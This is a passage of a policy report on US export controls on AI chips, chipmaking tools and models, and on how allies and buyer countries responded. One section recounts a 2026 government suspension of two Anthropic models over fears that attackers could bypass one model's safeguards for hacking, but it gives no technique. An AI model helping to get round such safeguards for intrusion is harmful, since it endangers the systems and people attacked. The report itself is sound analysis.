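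### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea matters to AI mainly for the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make. In December 2024 Washington required licences for sales of this memory to China, including memory made abroad with American technology. The South Korean government added no control of its own, so the restriction depends on American law and on the companies' willingness to obey it.

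Samsung and SK Hynix have good reason to comply with American export controls. Both make a large share of their ordinary memory chips at factories in China, and those factories need American equipment. Washington exempted the companies from its October 2022 controls for one year, and in 2023 made the exemption indefinite. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the exemption at the end of the year, and then gave them permission for 2026 only. An approval that expires every year gives Washington more influence over the companies than an indefinite one, but it also makes planning harder for them and is a poor reward for their compliance so far.

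Taiwan went further in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list. Taiwanese companies have since needed a government licence to export controlled goods to either. This made little difference to TSMC's direct business with Huawei, which American rules had ended in 2020. It probably mattered more to smaller Taiwanese suppliers whose goods American rules did not cover.

Taiwan also had its own reason to act. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. The discovery exposed TSMC to American penalties and embarrassed Taiwan's government, which relies on the United States for defence. It is therefore hard to say whether Taiwan was responding to a particular American request or protecting the wider relationship.

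### What Chinese retaliation cost the Dutch

In autumn 2025 Beijing quickly punished the Netherlands, an American ally, in a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which was on the American Entity List. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended the list's restrictions to companies owned by listed ones, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at the company, saying it feared the loss of important technology and production.

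Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe but sends most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. On 4 October Beijing stopped exports from there. The chips often cost only a few cents, but a car needs hundreds of them and manufacturers cannot switch suppliers quickly. Within weeks Honda was short of chips, and European carmakers were warning that they could be next.

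Washington and Beijing settled much of the dispute between themselves, although the Dutch government had carried out a policy that Washington favoured and suffered the retaliation. According to amuse on X, Trump suspended the ownership rule for a year, and in return Beijing allowed trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume and eased its controls on rare earths. The Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November.

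The Nexperia dispute is an imperfect guide to how China would retaliate over ASML. The Dutch took over a Chinese-owned company, which is more provocative than refusing to sell a machine, and China needs ASML more than it needed Nexperia's head office. But the dispute showed that Beijing can do serious damage with a product that no government had thought worth protecting, so an ally that tightens its chip controls cannot easily predict how much harm the retaliation will do.

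### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would set a deadline for allies to align their controls with Washington's, instead of relying on requests. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a version later that month. According to CSIS, the bill's main foreign targets are ASML and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon.

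The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) asks each ally that makes important chipmaking equipment to do two things:

1. Refuse to sell that equipment anywhere in China. The ban would cover every immersion DUV machine, along with several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It would spare existing factories in China that foreign companies own, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.
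2. Require licences to supply or service a much wider range of goods at certain Chinese factories, and normally refuse them. These include factories that make advanced chips, any plant belonging to Huawei, SMIC or a few other named companies, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment.

If an ally refuses, the Commerce Department must itself impose the same restrictions on that country's companies. The Senate text extends American authority to any machine with American content, however little, and to any machine containing a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan would in effect lose the exemption that lets their toolmakers export from home without an American licence.

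The penalties would fall on companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to write to the toolmakers' chief executives, explaining the law's requirements and the penalties for violations. Existing American law allows up to 20 years in prison for people who deliberately break export controls. An ally could end the American restrictions at any time by adopting equivalent ones, but Washington would restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

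The House and Senate texts differ on timing and on how much discretion officials have:

| | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that all allies have complied |
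| Expiry | None | After five years |

If Trump signed the law on 20 December 2026, the Senate text would give allies until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension. The House text would give them until 17 August, or 16 October with the extension. Under either text, Chinese companies could stockpile in the meantime, as they did in 2023. Both texts require officials who grant an extension to explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

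### The fight over the bill

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June. Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure Congress did not pass it. A week later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

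ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

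On 30 November the dispute widened beyond the Netherlands. The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that the French trade minister said the EU would respond if the law hurt European companies. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own industrial interest, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. According to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, agreed to keep talking but pointed out that the bill came from Congress.

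Congress has still moved closer to passing the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April by 36 votes to 8. On 12 November, after the midterm elections, three Republican committee chairmen called for adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in early December. The bill is therefore likely to become law, but Congress has yet to vote on the final package. If it doesn't pass the package before the new Congress sits in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

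Toolmakers won one concession. The earlier texts would have led officials to refuse nearly all servicing at the restricted Chinese factories. The latest version requires American permission for that work but does not ban it outright, Eastland reports. The change could matter a great deal to ASML, because an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch could approve most applications.

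Critics of the bill argue that a fixed demand would make allies less willing to bargain. Amuse on X imagines Jetten offering to stop servicing ASML's best machines at several advanced Chinese factories right away, if the company could keep supplying some older ones. Washington might gain more from that offer than from a broader ban that took months to work. But the House text would not let officials accept the offer unless it had the same practical effect as the American rules, so Jetten would have little reason to make it.

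Supporters reply that a deadline gives allies a reason to take Washington seriously. History offers some support for both sides. Miller found that American threats against nuclear programmes became believable only after Congress passed laws requiring penalties, which supports setting a deadline. But in the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments defied an American rule they had never accepted, and the EU's language about "imposed" controls suggests some would like to do so again.

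### Chips for China, but no machines?

European politicians also complain that Washington asks their companies to give up sales to China while letting Nvidia sell chips there, including the H200 under licence. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). An ally that thinks Washington is protecting its own companies will doubt that the controls are about security.

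American supporters of the bill think the current rules are unfair to American companies rather than to allied ones. Senator Pete Ricketts, its lead sponsor in the Senate, says American toolmakers are losing Chinese sales to allied rivals that face looser rules. Selling China some older chips while refusing it lithography machines is also consistent, if the aim is to keep China from producing its own chips. A chip that China buys adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can keep making chips for many years.

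Congress has also begun to answer the complaint. The same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the approach as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China". But the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, and although Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China, it could apparently start again with the administration's approval. ASML would lose sales of machines that are also well behind its best, so the Dutch would still have some grounds for complaint.

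### What moved each government

Intelligence and high-level pressure worked best on the Dutch in 2019, over EUV machines, when ASML had little to lose and no competitor could take the order. They would probably work less well now. Freedom Bunker quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research institute, as arguing that Europeans see Russia as their main security problem and suspect Washington of accommodating it. A government that doubts American judgement about Russia will give less weight to new evidence about Chinese chips.

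Through negotiation, Washington got Japan and the Netherlands to adopt export controls together in 2023, and both have kept them despite the cost. But the negotiations were slow, and the controls covered only what each government was willing to write into its own law. The Dutch restricted the two older DUV models after Washington had already claimed the right to license them, which suggests that limited compulsion can work on a close ally. The Dutch government lost little by adopting a rule that ASML already had to follow in practice, and it regained the power to decide on each sale.

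Washington needed little help from the South Korean government to influence the country's chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix follow American rules because they depend on American equipment, including at their Chinese factories. Washington therefore doesn't have to negotiate with Seoul, but Seoul has no policy of its own to enforce if the companies learn to do without that equipment. Taiwan's own export control list is more durable in this respect, although it came five years after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC.

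The MATCH Act would test Washington's ability to compel its allies much more than the dispute over two DUV models did. So far the threat of it has led to lobbying and European solidarity but no new Dutch controls, though the Dutch have little reason to concede while Congress might still drop the bill. If it passes, they may restrict some servicing and a few more machines to keep control of the licensing, as they did in 2024. They are less likely to adopt the whole package, because Dutch law makes it hard to single out China or named Chinese companies. Amuse on X reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, would instead ask the Trump administration not to enforce the act. He has some reason to think it might agree, because it hesitated for a long time over Megaspeed.

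## What do the countries that buy the chips do?

Malaysia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hold few chokepoints in the chip supply chain. China can't get a lithography machine from any of them, but Chinese companies may be able to use the AI chips these countries import. Washington's main tool with such countries is its control over how many American chips they get and on what conditions. The Biden administration tried to set those conditions for the whole world in one rule. The Trump administration dropped that rule and has relied on separate deals, a coalition called Pax Silica and, since November 2026, new licence requirements.

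### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week. It sorted countries into three tiers:

1. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely.
2. Most other countries could buy chips up to a national cap, which ran to the end of 2027.
3. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Macau was in this tier too.

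BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each second-tier country could buy 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. That was about three times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

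Governments could double their cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it. The rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also revised an older scheme that made it easier for approved data centres to buy chips. American cloud companies could build data centres in second-tier countries without counting towards the caps, but had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

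According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rule also required buyers in favoured countries to certify, for certain transactions, that they would not rent the chips' computing power to customers elsewhere through a cloud service.

The second tier included Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, India and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them the NATO allies Poland and Portugal. Capping chip exports to Poland makes some sense if the aim is to limit how many countries can train a frontier model, but it does little to keep chips from China. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

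### The Gulf deals

The Gulf states could offer cheap energy and very large investment funds. Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE the same week BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. During the trip, Nvidia promised Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, 18,000 of its best chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

The Emirati company G42 agreed to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about 200 times the power of Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with Washington's, to stop chips from being diverted, and to pay for data centres in the United States at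 least as large as those it built at home.

G42 had already changed its behaviour to get American technology. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems as part of the arrangements for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024.

The approvals came much more slowly than the announcements. The first licences under the UAE deal, in October 2025, reportedly covered American companies' data centres and left out G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of its annual share under the reported agreement. Chips that have been authorised may not yet have been delivered. Microsoft said that month that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 older A100 chips in the UAE, all under licences from the Biden administration.

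Washington gains leverage by releasing the chips in batches, because once a customer has installed some, only the prospect of more gives it a reason to keep its promises. The Commerce Department has kept this leverage over the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November 2026 rule, reports that chips going to the UAE need a licence unless the transaction involves only companies that Washington has approved in advance.

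### How to use a chip without importing it

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to train a model on 5,000 chips that it is not allowed to import. A cloud company in Singapore buys the chips and installs them in a data centre in Malaysia. The Beijing company rents them and sends its code and training data over the internet. When the training ends, it downloads the weights and runs the model in China on whatever chips it has. The Beijing company gets the same model it would have trained on imported chips, and nobody has smuggled anything.

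American law did not clearly forbid this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The business grew large. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspected of smuggling, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years and runs data centres in Malaysia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. As rumours of a new rule spread in November 2026, Chinese AI companies tried to reserve capacity abroad before it arrived.

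### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two licence requirements for advanced chips. One covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The other covers all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

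Companies based in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need the five-country licence if the exporter reports the shipment. The worldwide requirement still applies to them. An American company could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, but would need one if it rented a large part of the centre to Alibaba.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already served such Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still approve many of them.

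"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or at several that work as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both can be right, because newer chips have a higher TPP. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about ten years to do the 10^26 calculations that regulators often use to identify the largest models. The threshold therefore rules out training a frontier model but allows research and smaller models. A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be enough to serve customers, but not for large training runs, which need chips that can exchange results constantly.

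BIS tried to close some other gaps. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers a data centre's non-Chinese customer if that customer is training a model for a Chinese company. An exporter must find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the operator won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. But BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those choosing videos or products for users. A chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so this exemption depends on honest reports and on somebody checking them.

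The new rule differs from its predecessor in whom it restricts and whom it favours:

| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Remote access rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Most countries outside a group of allies | Five countries, and data centres with Chinese customers |
| Limit on chips | About 50,000 H100s per country | No national cap |
| Who gets easier access | 18 allies and approved companies | Companies based in the United States |
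| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | No control |

BIS may not have the legal power to regulate remote use. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS went ahead without waiting for it to become law. A court could ask why the agency sought a power it now claims it already had. BIS can answer that it is still regulating chips, which it has always had the authority to do, by setting conditions on their use.

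BIS also argues that some older arrangements were already illegal before November. In its view, an exporter needed a licence even then if a Chinese company was behind the purchase or would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster considers this reading contestable, but Washington can use it to threaten companies that thought they had found a legal route.

### The response in Southeast Asia

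Within days, Singapore and Malaysia both promised to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use Singapore to evade them. Most of the chips sold through Singapore never arrive there. In 2025 the country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips stayed there. Wong thought Singapore could manage losing transit trade and worried more about local companies' access to chips.

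Malaysia has more to lose, because data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the rule could reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports. That was CIMB's worst case, in which the rule disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of the capacity under construction. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply." His government also promised to tell data-centre operators not to serve companies on Washington's blacklist.

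These governments made their promises quickly, whereas the Dutch long resisted controls on chipmaking machines. A Malaysian data centre that loses its Chinese customers may find others, but one that loses its supply of Nvidia chips cannot buy the same product elsewhere. Washington has also threatened governments directly, saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing of chips. But data-centre operators have to carry out the promises their governments made. The first real evidence of whether they do will come after 17 February, when data centres with large Chinese customers must have a licence or stop serving them.

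The exemption for American companies may cause more resentment than the licences. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA for *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule will be hard on anyone who wants to own chips, including telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects. Those who rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected. The exemption makes enforcement easier, since Washington can supervise Amazon or Microsoft more closely than a little-known company in Johor. It also gives the American companies an advantage over local competitors, so Southeast Asian governments have reason to suspect a commercial motive.

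Beijing objected partly on these countries' behalf. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as accusing Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry did not say what Malaysia or Singapore could expect if they complied with the restrictions.

### Pax Silica

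The Trump administration also has a friendlier way to organise its partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The UAE, Canada, the Netherlands and the European Union attended the talks but did not join, according to The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*. The State Department said that the coalition was not meant to isolate any country. But Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of it, presented it as part of winning the AI race when he spoke at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute in Washington. He said that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

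The coalition grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that by June 2026 its members included the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar and the UAE. That month, 35 countries signed a broader declaration on AI opportunity. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

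Ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. No European Union country signed, although several belong to the group. The State Department did not explain their absence in its announcement, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints with the declaration's full text. India, Qatar and the UAE signed at the "Founders Retreat" even though they were not among Pax Silica's first signatories, so the event was not limited to founders. The Netherlands was fighting the MATCH Act at the time and had reason to be wary of a new promise to guard technology.

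The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor". Sensitive technology includes goods, software, knowledge and the means of making them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and computer networks. The text covers technology that would give "hostile actors" a military advantage or economic leverage, and technology whose misuse could endanger the signatories. These correspond roughly to the two aims of AI nonproliferation, holding back a rival and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The text doesn't mention China, so a government can sign without agreeing that a Chinese company renting chips in Johor is a hostile actor.

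The declaration proposes five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

The San Francisco Declaration is not binding. It reaffirms cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what its policy is. COCOM had no treaty either, but its members agreed on lists of goods and could veto one another's exceptions. The declaration has no list, veto or penalties. Participants had to compromise even on vocabulary, and according to a footnote, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence for some of them.

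Signing also brought little protection from American controls. Within about a day, BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk. According to Holland & Knight, the same rule introduced the licence requirement for the UAE and made it harder for Israeli chip designers to have their most advanced chips manufactured. Three of the nine partners that had just promised to work with Washington to protect AI supply chains therefore faced new US restrictions. Governments deciding whether to join a working group will notice that membership didn't exempt Singapore, though BIS can reply that controls should follow the risk of diversion, regardless of who has signed a declaration.

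Governments that join can also lose support at home. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### China's organisation and the governments in between

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body a year earlier, when he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government gave it three purposes: to deepen cooperation on innovation, help developing countries build up their own AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards. None of these requires a member to stop using American chips, so a government gives up little by joining.

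Beijing contrasts this openness with Pax Silica. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's paraphrase (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want all the chips Huawei makes. So for now Beijing can offer other countries open-weight models, training and a voice in setting standards more easily than large numbers of advanced chips.

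Many governments deal with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO because it borders China and sells it oil, gas and uranium, but also wants American investment. Singapore and Australia helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but both have kept talking to Beijing about AI. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The announcement shows that Malaysian officials saw the appeal of a second supplier, though its withdrawal suggests they also thought it risky to choose Huawei openly.

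### Are two camps forming?

The strongest evidence for two camps is in hardware. Since November 2026, a data centre outside China has had to choose between large Chinese customers and a secure supply of American chips, unless it can get a licence. A company in Thailand faces this choice even though its government is friendly with both countries. If Washington enforces the rule, the world's advanced computing power will be more sharply divided by who may use it.

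The division is much weaker in diplomacy. Kazakhstan can belong to both AI organisations because neither requires it to leave the other, whereas no country belonged to both COCOM and the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Washington was preparing for talks with Beijing on AI safety in the week of the San Francisco signing, so it could hardly tell Singapore or Australia to stop their own talks with Beijing. Those countries' talks may even help the United States, since a government that trades with both powers can pass on warnings about a dangerous model.

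Software divides countries less than chips do. A hospital in Jakarta can run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips rented from an American cloud company. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO stops it, and the new American licence requirements don't either, unless the hospital is working for a Chinese company. So a country can depend on the United States for computing power, use Chinese models, and take its safety rules from somewhere else.

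This mixture suits most buyers, but it depends on Huawei's small output. Washington can make demands on Malaysia because Malaysia has no other supplier of comparable chips. If Huawei could fill large orders abroad, even with slower chips, governments that resent the American licences would have an alternative. They could bargain with Washington for better terms, or Beijing could attach its own conditions and make it harder to belong to both organisations.

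## What happened when Washington restricted a model instead of a chip?

If Washington tightens its rules, a Malaysian company keeps the American chips it has already bought, but it can lose access that same evening to an American model it uses over the internet. Users of Anthropic's two newest models, including those in the United States, lost access this way in June 2026.

### From release to reversal

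Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that both models now needed a licence for any use abroad or by a foreign national in the United States, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Officials feared that attackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to break into computer systems.

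The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process for doing so. Axios noted that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use.

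Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Reddie reports that it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

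Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, computing power for testing them, and prompt warnings about misuse. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

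It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the order, because most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on the market. The concern began with a report by Amazon researchers in which Fable 5 found software flaws. Anthropic says that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners help that they could already get from a Chinese company.

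Officials had some reason to act quickly. Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A short halt to check whether the bypass went further was defensible.

Halting access only for foreigners made less sense. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China's access. The order didn't have to cut off Danish hospitals to address that worry, and if it was meant to stop criminals, it should have covered American criminals too.

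### Can access be an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department does not have to publish a rule first. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, the letter cited two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
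- Export regulations let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, which the department had never done. The January 2025 rule had covered only weights. American law counts information as "technology" if somebody needs it to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify that item.

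Treating access as an export was a bigger change. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if they transferred no source code or technology. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check a program, the weights stay on the company's servers, so the old advice would not have counted this as an export. The June letter required the company to get a licence before the customer could use the model.

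The letter also applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its powers. The court may never decide the question because the department lifted the order so quickly.

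The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used similar reasoning in its November rule on foreign data centres. But that rule has a published text, a numerical threshold and a 60-day comment period, so companies can at least work out whether it applies to them. Model developers have no comparable published standard for judging whether their next model will need a licence, because BIS repealed the January 2025 controls on model weights in the same document.

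Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control based on them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) seeks action from Congress instead, warning that until then, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little notice.

### What the allies heard

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported that he also called the shutdown further illustration of why Europe needed more "technological sovereignty". Europeans use the phrase to mean the ability to keep using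 critical technology without depending on another government's goodwill.

The Decoder reports in *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that European researchers agreed the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", in which European governments would invest jointly in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing, as they did in the aircraft maker.

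Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build a competitor to Mythos or Fable. He would have Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, and back them with credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said European models would be difficult to build because the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind and Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity to run them.

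Röttger's approach looks more realistic for the next few years. But an ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have helped a European customer in June, because the company had to obey American law whatever it had promised. The guarantee has to come from the American government, which is presumably why Röttger also wants trade threats.

The order gave Britain no exemption, although the two countries share intelligence and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. In *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key compares Britain's position to its reliance on the United States for its Trident nuclear missiles. She thinks model restrictions could be worse because they would shut Britain out of a technology altogether. She also describes *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors who want several middle powers, including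 Britain, to bargain for access together.

Gulf countries were not exempt either. The UAE had promised to align its security rules with Washington's in return for chips, but that promise did not protect its companies when Washington restricted a model.

### A list that nobody has published

After June, Washington relied more on informal requests than on licences. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. In July, officials began deciding which companies would get early access to frontier models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

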